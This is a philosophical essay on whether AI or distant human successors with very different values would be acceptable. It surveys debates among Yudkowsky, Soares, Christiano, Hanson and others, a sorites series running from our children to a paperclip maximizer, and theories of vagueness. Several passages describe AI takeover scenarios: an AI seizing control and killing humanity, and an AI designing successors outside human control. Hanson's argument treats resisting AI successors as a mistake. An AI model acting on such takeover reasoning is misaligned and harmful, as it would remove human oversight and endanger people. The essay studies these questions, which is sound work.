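The researcher Katja Grace makes a similar objection, which Carlsmith reports. She observes that Yudkowsky's examples are special kinds of "slightly different". Deleting boredom from a mind, like leaving the yeast out of a bread recipe, is a small change only if we count items on a list. But a baker who gets every quantity wrong by 3% will still produce a loaf. So the examples show that some small errors ruin everything, but not how common such errors are.

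Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that even a small error in a goal can do great damage. A third agent might care about all ten components almost exactly as much as we do, but treat them as interchangeable, so that more of one makes up for less of another. If it cares 1% more about understanding than about the rest, and a unit of resources produces the same amount of any component, it will put everything into understanding and nothing into the other nine. The resulting future is worthless when measured by the product of the components, even though the agent's priorities are nearly ours. An error in the *form* of a goal can therefore matter much more than an error in the weights.

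The reply assumes that such errors are likely, which nobody has shown. Carlsmith says that the reasoning about extreme optimisation is not airtight, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the two standards diverge. The reply also assumes an agent that wants as much as possible. An agent that wanted at least one paperclip could meet that goal without taking over galaxies. Finally, the argument as stated isn't specific to machines, so it might also apply to differences between humans.

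### Would a little kindness be enough?

Many people expect a clever AI to share at least the broad, generous part of our values. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares says he would be much keener on rapid progress in AI if he believed this. He fears losing the wish that all sorts of beings should flourish in their own ways, which he regards as a human value like any other. He complains that people mistake this fear for a wish that machines prefer vanilla ice cream as he does.

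He makes the point with two parables. In one, humans spread to the stars and meet the Ant Queen's Horde. The Horde's drones say they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but the humans are too strong, so they will trade instead. The humans ask whether the drones, as fellow sentient beings, don't care about other sentient beings. The drones reply that only the Queen is sentient and that caring about others is a human notion. In the other parable, two engineers reassure each other that their AI won't pursue anything as simple as paperclips. The AI then takes over, kills everyone and fills the universe with puppet shows that are all different and have no one to watch them. This parable is for people who assume that a complicated goal must be an interesting one.

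The longest dispute in the comments began with Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. He called the title's claim, that cosmopolitan values aren't free, an essential step in explaining why handing over the universe is a weighty decision. But he disputed the impression he got from the parables, that an AI that seized control would almost certainly care so little about humans that it would kill them for their atoms.

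Christiano used "kindness" narrowly to mean caring whether the weak creatures who happen to exist get what they want. He argued that humans collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to this. An AI with the universe at its disposal could give humanity a decent life using about a trillionth of its resources. The only intelligent minds we have observed, humans, have this trait, so it would be strange to be confident that an AI would have a million times less of it. Human preferences are also a jumble, and the more jumbled a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that a trillionth of them are kind. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

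Soares answered that "what they want" covers too many things. A mind might grant people's wishes as they state them, and only the most careful wishers would come out alive and well. It is also unclear whether a mind that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures who understood friendship. An AI might take the same liberty in "helping" us and turn us into something we would hate to become.

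Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound harder than it is. If you try to help some creatures and they plainly dislike it, you try something else or leave them alone. People manage this without working out what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. Soares said he was picturing a different case, in which the creatures lack very consistent preferences and agree to each change in turn, but end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. He did shift a little, taking more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, though he still thought death was more likely.

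Oliver Habryka, who also took part, doubted that kindness would survive reflection. He suspected that after enough thought he wouldn't favour the minds alive in 2022 over better ones that could exist, and that an AI might likewise prefer some idealised human to the actual ones. Christiano didn't believe that humans would abandon nearly all their kindness to existing beings if they had time to think, and he expected most people to find the suggestion implausible. Another commenter asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind wouldn't also be one-trillionth cruel. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways we would hate.

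Much of this argument is about whether humanity would survive, not whether the successor would be any good. If Christiano is right and the AI reserves a trillionth of its resources for a happy human colony, that would matter enormously to the colonists. But if puppet shows occupied everything else, almost all of the future would still be empty. Slight kindness could therefore spare humanity while almost all of Soares's fear about the future remained.

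Christiano also summarised a view in the thread that does bear on the rest of the universe. He said that people who are more willing to hand over control find the paperclip example rigged. If we instead imagine that the AI wants something bizarre and meaningless to us, but that its desire arose in the same way as our own odd desires, we may feel that our positions could easily have been reversed and that we owe the AI some respect. Soares had written his parable of the puppet shows to answer this thought. Christiano replied that much of the parable's force comes from how silly the shows are and from everybody dying along the way.

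### Which minds people will actually make

The phrase "most possible minds" is slippery because nobody is going to pick a mind at random. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies more on the effects of training. The economist Robin Hanson quotes its main claims in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar, but once they were clever enough, they invented sucralose, a sweetener without the energy that made sugar worth wanting. Similarly, an AI that behaves well in training may later want things its makers never intended. The book predicts that what AI systems really want "will bear little resemblance to anything nice". It says most AI systems would no more want a future of happy, free people than most aliens would want to keep a prime number of stones in their homes.

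Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that a mechanical mind could marvel at the universe if people carefully built it to do so, but they deny that this will happen by accident. They don't claim that machines are incapable of joy.

Hanson thinks the reasoning proves far too much, because it would condemn any descendants who changed. He also questions its premises. He suspects that joy is common among minds and that past training is some guide to later wants. He also thinks people might keep influencing AI systems long after building them, by rewarding some kinds of behaviour over others.

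Neither side has much evidence about joy. In the discussion under the 2009 essay, one participant rated an evolved species as highly likely to feel something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to want novelty as we do, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. If that is roughly right, Hanson may be correct about evolved minds. But two of Yudkowsky's three imagined minds can be full of joy, one while reliving the same moment and the other while celebrating discoveries it never made. Common joy would therefore answer his fear of a universe without any good experience, but not his other worries. How reassuring that is depends on how much of a future's worth we think consists in joy.

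In a discussion under a repost of Hanson's review, Falk Lieder argued that the taste for sucralose was foreseeable, because any creature with limited brainpower will recognise useful things by a few of their features and so be fooled by anything new that shares them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, monasticism or chess that way. Perhaps we can foresee that a mind's wants will stray from its training, and some of the simpler ways they will stray, without foreseeing what it will come to love most.

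Matthew Barnett, a researcher who is more hopeful about AI than Yudkowsky and Soares, expects AI systems to acquire most of our social and moral concepts because developers train them on human writing. He thinks they will probably be conscious too. He therefore sees no more reason to deny them a share in the future than to deny one to human children whose values differ from their parents'. He also values satisfying a being's preferences for the being's own sake, whatever those preferences are. His evidence was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote. After testing it for dozens of hours, he judged it more thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, including on strange thought experiments that almost certainly weren't in its training data.

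A mind can understand a concept without caring about what it refers to, as a skilled torturer understands pain. Barnett allows that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it, but he thinks it simpler to suppose that its good behaviour is genuine. His argument does weaken the picture of an AI as a mind picked at random, since learning from human writing surely makes some values more likely than others, but it doesn't show which ones. People wrote down their cruelty along with their kindness, so a mind that had learned from all of it could turn out kind or cruel.

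In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, Millidge makes the related complaint that human values are treated as an arbitrary, ineffable set of bits whose origin nobody knows. If our values have causes we can understand, then similar causes might produce similar values in other minds. Defenders of fragility would ask how similar the causes must be, and a training run in a data centre resembles a childhood in only some respects.

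In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano had already given a reason not to trust an AI's aims just because we sympathize with it. He asks when an AI that doesn't share our goals would still be a good successor, and he distinguishes an AI that can suffer, and so deserves moral concern, from an AI whose preferences it would be good to satisfy. A machine might have the first property without the second, just as a vandal can suffer even though it would be bad to let him carry out his plans. Christiano thinks the second property matters more for the long-run future. He also thinks it is as reasonable to compare AI systems to corporations as to children, and few of us would want a company's pursuit of profit to spread across the galaxy.

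He argues that some unaligned AIs could be acceptable successors. Part of his case depends on cooperation between civilisations that never meet, where each acts generously because it expects others who reason the same way to do so too. On that argument, we could have reason to hand the future to an AI even if its projects meant little to us. But the reason would apply only to cooperative minds, so someone would still have to find out which minds were cooperative.

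### Good futures that fall far short of the best

One can accept the multiplying model without expecting paperclips. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the 2025 series *Better Futures* from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the model to argue that even a pleasant and peaceful civilisation could easily miss most of the value open to it. They call a future close to the best we could achieve a "eutopia". They suggest that a future's worth may be the product of many fairly independent factors, so that doing badly on just one loses most of what was possible. A civilisation could be rich, free and happy and yet mistreat its digital minds, mistake what makes a life go well, or leave unused most of the space it could have filled with good lives.

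If a future's worth is the product of several factors, a high score is hard to reach. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. The average future then has about 3% of the best possible worth, and fewer than one in a thousand reaches half. Real factors are surely connected, because people who reason well about one moral question have some advantage with the next. People can also correct mistakes they notice. Both facts would raise the odds.

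The result also depends on whether a future's worth keeps rising with its size. If twice as many good lives are always twice as good, a civilisation that settles one galaxy out of a billion has achieved only a tiny fraction of what was possible. If worth levels off once there are enough good lives, the same civilisation may have done very well.

Even on the demanding view, a future can be far worse than the best possible one without being bad. A civilisation that achieved only 3% of the greatest possible value might still contain trillions of lives better than any human has ever lived. Someone deciding whether to accept a successor may reasonably care more about whether its members have good lives than about how far it falls short of perfection. A galaxy of kind and curious beings who never invented music would fall short of the best possible galaxy, but very few people would prefer it to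 be empty.

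## The slippery slope, step by step

The standard objection to the cosmopolitan position starts from our readiness to accept our own children and ends with paperclips:

1. Our children are acceptable successors.
2. If one successor is acceptable, then so is any other that differs from it only slightly.
3. A series of slight differences leads from our children to a paperclip maximizer.
4. Therefore a paperclip maximizer is an acceptable successor.

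People who dislike strange successors use the argument to warn that a cosmopolitan who accepts the early departures will have no way to refuse the last one. The same argument can also be used by people who welcome any successor to encourage others to do the same, since anyone who accepts their own children has apparently already agreed to everything else.

The argument is a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten billion grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if you keep removing grains, you must eventually call a single grain a heap. Theron Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, calls the opening claim the initiation premise. Here, that is the claim about our children. The tolerance premise then extends the claim from each case to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia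 of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites also needs an ordered series whose neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first member and false of the last.

### From our children to paperclips in 501 generations

Suppose each generation keeps 99% of its parents' values and replaces the other 1% with an interest in paperclips. A generation's values here are the things it spends time and materials on for their own sake. Present-day humans are stage 0 and our children are stage 1. The losses compound, so the share of our values left at stage *n* is 0.99^*n*.

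| Stage | Share of our values left | How its members live |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | As we do |
| 1 | 0.99 | As we do, with a mild fondness for paperclips |
| 100 | 0.37 | Two or three days a week for family, friends and music, and the rest for paperclips |
| 200 | 0.13 | About one day a week for everything except paperclips |
| 300 | 0.05 | Two or three weeks a year for everything except paperclips |
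| 500 | 0.007 | Two or three days a year for everything except paperclips |
| 501 | 0 | A paperclip maximizer |

The last step is no bigger than the others. People at stage 500 already devote more than 99% of their efforts to paperclips, so a child who drops the yearly holiday still keeps more than 99% of what its parents valued.

The tolerance premise also works in reverse. If a paperclip maximizer is unacceptable, then stage 500, which differs from it only slightly, must be unacceptable too, and the same reasoning eventually leads to the conclusion that our children are unacceptable. Hrafn Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes some opponents of abortion who argue in this direction. They reason by small steps from the permissibility of abortion soon after conception to its permissibility just before birth, find that absurd, and conclude that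 abortion soon after conception is impermissible too. Asgeirsson replies that anyone who handles a sorites this way is committed to saying that nothing is permissible. The premise can make every successor acceptable or every successor unacceptable, depending on where we start, so it gives us no reason to believe either result.

### Acceptable to whom?

"Acceptable" might mean that the previous generation approves or that we do. Much of the argument's force comes from switching between these two meanings.

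The first case is approval by parents. Suppose that parents approve of a child who keeps at least 95% of what they value. Every parent in the series rates its child at 0.99 or slightly higher, so every parent approves. The tolerance premise is then true throughout the series, and the conclusion is also true, because stage 500 approves of the paperclip maximizer. This needn't trouble anyone, since stage 500 already makes paperclips on all but a few days of the year and would naturally approve of a child that makes them every day.

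To reach a conclusion about *our* approval, the argument needs an extra premise, that if we approve of our children and they approve of theirs, then we must approve of our grandchildren, and so on. This premise treats approval as transitive, and it fails early in the series. By the same 95% standard, we would approve of stage 5, which keeps 95.1% of our values, but disapprove of stage 6, which keeps 94.1%, even though stage 5 would approve of stage 6.

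If "acceptable" means approved by us, the extra premise is unnecessary, but the tolerance premise is false. Suppose we would accept any successor that kept at least half of our values. Stage 68 keeps 50.5% of them and stage 69 keeps just under 50%, so stage 68 is the last acceptable one. With a standard of 90%, the last acceptable stage would be 10, and with a standard of 10%, it would be 229. Whatever the right standard is, there must be a last acceptable stage, because the share of our values that is kept falls from 100% to 0% and must cross any standard in between.

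The computer scientist Scott Aaronson seems to find it reassuring when neighbouring generations approve of each other. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation between Aaronson and Robin Hanson, warning that he has compressed their words. In Lantz's version, Aaronson says that people don't mind each generation changing by 1%, even if the distant result is very different, but do mind an abrupt takeover. He adds that he shares few interests with his two-year-old self, who knew nothing of quantum computing, but still identifies with that child because he can identify with himself at 30, who could identify with himself at 20, and so on. Hanson replies that AI will change continuously too, with each version much like the one before.

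Aaronson traces his chain backwards from a grown man who is presumably content with how he turned out. A torturer could trace a similar chain back to his early childhood. Such a chain shows where a person came from, but not whether anyone at the start had reason to want the result. There may be other reasons to prefer slow change. Aaronson says, for example, that an abrupt takeover leaves us less opportunity to influence whatever replaces us.

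Step-by-step approval can lead to a bad outcome even when one person, rather than a series of generations, makes all the choices. Asgeirsson recounts Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that delivers electric shocks and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each increase of one setting is too small to feel and earns $10,000, so each seems worth accepting. At the top setting, the self-torturer has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

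The 99% figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each generation kept 99.9% of what its parents valued, 61% of our values would survive 500 steps. If half of our values were permanent and the other half shrank by 1% a generation, at least half would always survive. Hanson thinks something like this is true of laughter, love, law and language, because they serve purposes that future societies will share. Later generations may also recover values that earlier ones dropped. The calculation shows that small losses can add up to an almost total loss while every parent is satisfied, but we would need evidence about how values actually change to know whether they will.

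### Vagueness, arbitrary lines and causal slides

People use the name "slippery slope" for several kinds of argument, and an answer to one may be useless against another.

Some arguments rely only on vagueness. Douglas Walton's *The Argument of the Beard* examines the tactic of telling an opponent that her criterion for a key term is vague, so she may not use the term and her argument fails. For example, someone might reject the paperclip maximizer because its future contains nothing of value. Her critic asks exactly how much value a future needs and, when she gives no number, concludes that her objection fails. By that standard, nobody could call a man bearded without first stating the minimum number of whiskers. Walton distinguishes this tactic from the heap argument, which tries to derive a false conclusion through many small steps, and from the slippery slope proper.

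Another objection is that any line would be arbitrary. Bernard Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguishes the "horrible result argument", an objection to what lies at the bottom of a slope, from the "arbitrary result argument", an objection to its being a slope at all. His example of a horrible result comes from fertility treatment, which leaves spare embryos that scientists may study for a limited time. Opponents fear that the limit will keep growing until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. Someone who objected to arbitrariness would instead ask why the limit falls on one day rather than the next.

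That complaint can be fair. If a world council welcomed stage 68 and forbade stage 69, the members of stage 69 could reasonably ask why they were treated differently. Courts already face this problem, as Asgeirsson shows with an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires the state to prosecute defendants "within a reasonable time". One more day never seems to make a reasonable delay unreasonable. Yet in a long row of otherwise identical defendants, each delayed one day longer than the last, a court must at some point try one and release the next. Endicott adds that replacing the vague phrase with an exact number of days may only move the arbitrariness elsewhere, because an exact rule can fail to reflect the reasons for having the law. But the unfairness concerns defendants near the boundary, and a delay of forty years is clearly too long.

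Causal slopes differ from the previous kinds because they are predictions. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) uses the term "slippery slope" for any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration might persuade people that owning a gun is a government-granted privilege. It might also discourage people from buying guns, leaving too few gun owners to defend themselves at the polls. And the police would know whose houses to search, which would make confiscation cheaper. Volokh finds the effect on cost fairly plausible but doubts that registration would change attitudes or voting strength enough to matter.

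On this account, a slide can happen even if there is an excellent place to stop. The risk depends on how likely the people who make the later decisions are to stop there. Williams raises a similar question when he says the central issue is what anyone means by a "natural progression" from one practice to another.

The paperclip series could contain several causal slides. One works through changing points of comparison. Volokh points out in *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* that a total ban on handguns looks like a large step while all handguns are legal. Once the law bans small, cheap ones, the total ban becomes the middle option between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. In the same way, stage 200 looks extreme to us but moderate to the successors at stage 199. Another slide works through precedent. Volokh notes in *Judicial-Judicial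 Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* that legal rules are often vague at the margins. Judges can therefore extend them a little at a time. If we announced that "slightly different" successors were welcome, later generations would decide how much difference counted as slight.

The most worrying slide happens because each generation hands over power as well as values. We will have no say in stage 69, because the people of stage 68 will decide whether to have such children, and they will approve. Their approval doesn't imply ours, but they don't need ours to go ahead. So someone who understands what is wrong with the sorites could still fear the slope.

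But such a person needs evidence. Asgeirsson argues that any workable answer to the sorites undermines a slippery-slope argument that relies on the sorites alone, and that the respectable arguments depend on facts about what accepting a judgement or rule is likely to cause. Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, explains that in these arguments the first action is wrong only because it probably leads to something that is wrong in itself. If accepting our own children made the paperclip maximizer no more likely than some other policy would, the causal objection to accepting them would disappear.

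### What a borderline stage would be

Most philosophers who study vagueness think the sorites contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. Their main answers give different accounts of the middle stages of the series, where people hesitate.

*A sharp but unknown boundary.* Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, there is a last acceptable stage, where the tolerance premise is false. Timothy Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundary by saying that we can know a vague word applies to something only if it also applies to things very slightly different. If stage 68 is the last acceptable one, a person who calls it acceptable is right only by luck, because she would also have called stage 69 acceptable. She can still know that stage 1 is acceptable, since stage 2 is too.

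According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even supporters of epistemicism admit that it sounds implausible. It may be especially hard to accept in ethics. Asgeirsson reports that Russ Shafer-Landau, who believes in objective moral truths, objects that epistemicism would make far too many of them unknowable. If the acceptability of a successor depends on what we would value on reflection, it would be odd if no amount of reflection could tell us whether stage 68 was acceptable.

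*Truth-value gaps.* Supervaluationists hold that our use of a word leaves its boundary partly unsettled. They call a statement true if it is true under every reasonable way of making the word precise. Suppose the reasonable standards for an acceptable successor range from keeping 20% of our values to keeping 80%. Stages 0 to 22 pass every standard, and stages 161 onwards fail every standard. For the stages in between, "this successor is acceptable" is neither true nor false.

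On this view, the tolerance premise is false because however we make "acceptable" precise, some stage passes and the next one fails. But different standards put the break in different places, so no particular stage can truly be called the last acceptable one. Critics find it strange that "some stage is the last acceptable one" could be true without being true of any particular stage. They also ask what determines where the gap between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable stages begins and ends, since 20% and 80% seem as arbitrary as 50%.

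Moral words raise a further difficulty. Asgeirsson describes a worry, shared by several philosophers, that accounts of this sort would let us settle moral quandaries by deciding how to talk. If a law defined "acceptable successor" to include stage 80, everyone would know what to call stage 80, but people could still be unsure whether to make way for it.

*Degrees of truth.* On a third view, truth comes in degrees. Suppose that "stage *n* is acceptable" is true to the degree that stage *n* keeps our values, so that it is 0.99 true for stage 1, 0.37 true for stage 100 and wholly false for stage 501. Under a standard rule, an "if … then …" statement falls short of complete truth by the amount of truth lost between its first half and its second. "If stage 0 is acceptable, so is stage 1" is then 0.99 true, and "if stage 100 is acceptable, so is stage 101" is about 0.996 true. None of the 501 steps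 is less than 0.99 true, which explains why the tolerance premise seems so reasonable. But the shortfalls add up to 1, which is enough to take us from complete truth to complete falsehood.

This fits the series well because the series was designed to vary in only one respect, whereas real successors would vary in many. One might have more music than we do and less friendship, another the reverse, and it may be impossible to say which is more acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the same problem with colours, since two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness without either being redder.

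The philosopher Diana Raffman offers a different kind of theory. She suggests that the tolerance premise tempts us because we confuse it with a claim about pairs. If you compare stages 68 and 69 side by side, you should give both the same verdict, since you can find no relevant difference between them. It doesn't follow that you must give stage 69, considered alone, the verdict you gave stage 68 on another occasion. A person going through the whole series could give both stages in each neighbouring pair the same verdict whenever she compared them, and still change her verdict at some point.

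None of these answers requires anyone to accept the paperclip maximizer, but they have different implications for stage 100. An epistemicist should think we might be badly wrong about it, while a supervaluationist may say there is no fact to be wrong about. A degree theorist would call it about a third acceptable, which is informative only if we can act on partial acceptance, for example by giving a successor a share of the future.

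### Could so much depend on so little?

Pummer doubts that philosophers can treat every argument of this form alike. A country or a heap can have vague boundaries without any deep mystery, because once we know how many grains there are and how they lie, "heap" and "not a heap" are just two descriptions of the same facts. Questions of value seem different to Pummer, because even if we know everything else about two populations, whether one would be better than the other still looks like a real question with two possible answers. If acceptability is like that, we can't settle the hard cases by choosing a definition.

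Pummer also finds *hypersensitivity* deeply puzzling, where a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another. It would be absurd, for example, if one more mild obscenity made a person deserve hell instead of heaven. Someone might object on these grounds to any line between acceptable and unacceptable successors, since the future could hardly be wonderful at stage 68 and dreadful at stage 69.

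A line doesn't have to work like that. Stage 69 keeps half a percentage point less of our values than stage 68, so we can call it slightly worse without calling it a catastrophe. The difference looks radical only if we attach a radical consequence to it, such as welcoming one stage and going to war with the other. A sensible policy would respond more strongly as the share fell, so that no single step changed the response much.

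Some steps might still make a large difference, and the loss of consciousness is the most likely example. Pummer imagines a person going gradually under anaesthetic. It may be hard to say when she stops being conscious, but at each moment it seems that she either feels something or she doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that the rest of a future's worth depends on consciousness. If he is right, and consciousness ended at some definite point in a series of successors, that one step would destroy nearly everything of value, even though it might involve only a tiny change in the machinery. The tolerance premise is therefore believable only for differences that are slight both physically and in their effect on value.

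### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

Derek Parfit used a similar series in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to ask when a person stops being the same person. He called it the Combined Spectrum because it varies both body and mind. In Pummer's version, Derek walks into an operating room where a scientist has a hundred switches, and each one she flips makes the person who walks out slightly less like him. That person is still Derek if she flips one switch, but if she flips all hundred, it is Greta, who has no particular connection to him.

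According to Pomona College's *Parfit's combined spectrum*, Parfit was arguing against Bernard Williams's claim that questions about personal identity must have definite answers. Most people feel that after fifty switches Derek must either have survived or not. Parfit thought that once we know how far the person who leaves is physically and psychologically connected with Derek, there is nothing more to find out. We could decide to say that Derek survives up to fifty switches, but Parfit said that because this choice would be arbitrary, "it cannot justify any claim about what matters."

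Likewise, if people agreed to treat stage 69 as the first unacceptable successor because half is a convenient number, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that stage 69 lacked something important. They would have to point to what had been lost by then, and almost the same things would have been lost by stage 68.

The Combined Spectrum differs from the series of generations in two ways. Its cases are all alternatives for the same minute, so we naturally compare each one with Derek himself. And nobody halfway along can approve of the next case, so we can't confuse the neighbours' approval with our own. That may be why few people who consider the whole spectrum conclude that Derek survives as Greta.

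The other difference, which matters more to the cosmopolitan, is that nothing is wrong with Greta. She isn't Derek, but she may have a better life than he did. A large change isn't necessarily a change for the worse. In a second series of generations, each might keep 99% of what its parents valued and replace the rest with something that we would value on reflection if we understood it. After 500 steps, less than 1% of our present values would remain, as in the paperclip series, but the future could be magnificent.

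The 99% calculation therefore measures how much of us is left, not how good the result is. A cosmopolitan can consistently accept the far end of the second series and reject the far end of the first, even though every step in both is the same size, because she judges successors by what replaces the lost values as well as by how much is lost. To make her accept the paperclips, an opponent would need a tolerance premise about slight losses of *worth*, and worth falls steadily only in the first series.

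### From a song to "something like music"

Hanson also reaches this discomfort by describing our values more and more abstractly, instead of changing the beings who hold them. In Lantz's paraphrase of his conversation with Katja Grace, Hanson begins with someone who likes a particular song. She might not mind if the song disappeared, as long as people still liked hip hop. She might not mind losing hip hop if people still liked music, or losing music if they still enjoyed *something like* music, meaning something complex, difficult and impressive that left room for skill and expression. Hanson asks where she should stop, and says it bothers him that there is no principle for choosing.

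The sequence is easy to extend. After "something like music" might come "any skilled activity", then "any complex activity", and then "any activity", which would include making paperclips. The whole sequence takes only about seven steps to reach the end that the generations reached in 501.

Because the moves are so large, we can see what we lose with each one. Going from one song to a whole genre loses very little, because whatever was good about the song is probably in other songs too. Going from music to something like music may lose more, but Hanson's description still includes people who enjoy it. Going further, to any complex activity, leaves out the enjoyment, which is one of the main reasons for caring about music. To decide how far to go, we can ask why we valued the more specific thing, and stop before the description becomes too general to include that reason.

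The method won't always give a clear answer, and Hanson gives a reason to think it often won't. He says we infer people's values from their choices, and that these inferences are reliable only for choices much like those people have actually made. When he tries to judge very abstract or distant options, he finds he has no strong feelings. People are also bad at telling what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means. For example, they may not know whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money.

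Asked for a principle, Grace answers that we have reason to preserve whatever we do in fact value. Hanson says we don't know what that is, but we can recognise a future that goes much too far without being able to name the best place to stop. Grace imagines a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger keeps rising. She is fairly sure that this world leaves out whatever she cares about, even though she isn't sure what that is.

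Hanson seems to agree about the last step, the paperclip maximizer. He dismisses it as a cartoonish extreme that no plausible process of evolution would favour, which is a claim about its likelihood, not its worth. But when the writer Zvi Mowshowitz presses him in another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, he says that he would find vast uniformity stretching to the horizon "pretty disappointing", and that he hopes for complex parts interacting in interesting ways. A galaxy of identical paperclips fails that standard. Someone who knows of no principle for choosing exactly where to stop may still have a good reason to stop before the last step.

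### What follows from the slope

Our children are acceptable successors, a paperclip maximizer isn't, and a series of slight changes connects them. So the tolerance premise, that a slight change never makes an acceptable successor unacceptable, can't be true at every step. Either it is false somewhere in the series, or acceptability comes in degrees and the premise is very nearly true at each step, with small errors that accumulate. It doesn't follow that there is no line, or that a line drawn in the middle is as bad as one drawn at the end. Anyone who presents the slope as an objection has already drawn a rough line, because the conclusion would embarrass only someone who finds the paperclip maximizer clearly worse than a child.

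## If strange values rule out machines, do they rule out future humans?

Many people would accept their own distant descendants as successors but reject self-improving machines. Robin Hanson considers this a double standard. In Lantz's paraphrase of his conversation with Zvi Mowshowitz, Hanson complains that people let their biological descendants have different values and practices but demand far more loyalty and similarity from AI systems. He argues that if strange values are a reason to reject machines, they are just as much a reason to reject the humans of the distant future.

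### The argument from parity

Hanson has made the case in several places. It comes to this:

1. Human values have changed greatly, mostly because of selection and circumstance rather than argument.
2. They will go on changing in this way with or without AI, and nothing obvious limits how far.
3. We accept our distant human descendants anyway.
4. Therefore we have no good ground for rejecting machine descendants because of their strange values.

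Hanson (2012) made an early form of the argument in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon about the dangers of AI. He wrote that their concerns depended little on how artificial or how intelligent our descendants would be, and followed instead from the general fact that faster change makes generations conflict more.

As evidence for the first premise, Hanson tells Katja Grace that attitudes to gender, family, work, religion and the cosmos have all changed. Cultures differ in their practices, and values spread when the cultures that hold them last, grow and attract imitators. When people took up farming, they acquired values that suited it. As they grew rich over the past few centuries, the pressure to hold these values eased, and they partly went back to the values of foragers. Hanson thinks we are now farmers at work, where we obey hierarchies, and foragers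 at home, where we enjoy travel, art and sexual freedom.

In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson objects that their argument would also rule out future humans. He divides all future creatures changed by training or selection into a small "us" and a big "them". He paraphrases the book's argument as saying that we can't predict what they will want and they will be much more powerful than we are, so they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. Nothing in this argument requires "them" to be machines rather than humans. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they consider culture minor compared with DNA.

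Some people Hanson has talked to answer that machines will change faster. He says the economy now doubles about every 15 years, and in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he suggests that an economy of digital minds might double every few months. If "a few" means three and values change in step with the economy, digital minds would change as much in 250 years as humans would in 15,000. Hanson asks why clock time should matter if both groups live through the same number of events. The speed probably doesn't affect how good the final result is, but it matters to anyone who hopes to influence that result, because biological humans would still think and pass laws at their present speed and would have a sixtieth of the time to notice a change they disliked.

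Others say human desires are less pliable than those of machines. Hanson sees much less difference, because culture makes us quite pliable too. Cultures vary enormously in their gods and marriage customs, but it is hard to name one whose members cared nothing for food, company or what others thought of them. Nobody has found a similar limit on what a machine could want.

The difference might also favour machines. In a comment under a repost of Hanson's review, a reader quoted Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and select ruthlessly against aggression. As long as developers and customers decide in the same way which AI systems get built, machines might stay closer to our values than human descendants, whom nobody breeds. This reassurance would not extend to an AI system that designed its successors without human control. By Boudry's own criterion,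 such a system would be feral, like an animal that escapes and chooses its own mates.

### Are machines our descendants?

According to the parity argument, we should treat humans and machines with equally strange values alike, either by accepting both or by rejecting both. Hanson appeals to descent to argue that we should accept both.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson says that future human-level AI systems will be "literally our descendants". He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For at least the last ten thousand years, he says, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. He argues that we are now giving AI systems our tendencies towards awe, laughter, love, art, law and liberty, and that they will pass on our genes because they will tend to give the same tendencies to the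 systems they help to build. Natural selection favours creatures that promote their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson thinks that anyone whose instinct is to fight AI systems is making an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares this to arguing that nobody should leave Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. He says it might make sense to take a side once both groups existed, but for now everyone's potential space descendants are still on Earth, so keeping them here does nothing for anybody's lineage. He applies the same reasoning to the space of possible minds, where humans occupy one small region and machines would spread further. He tells Mowshowitz that "Earth people" is an *infertile faction*, a group you can favour without spreading your genes or your culture. He also considers one's own generation an infertile faction,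 but one's family a fertile one.

Hanson mentions an exception to the analogy in Quillette. Some hostility to space might make sense for people who expect their descendants to do worse there than others would. People with biological children may be in that position with machines, because their children could board a spaceship but couldn't become AI systems, except perhaps by uploading. The analogy therefore works only if we count culture as genes and care about passing on our culture at least as much as about our children's prospects.

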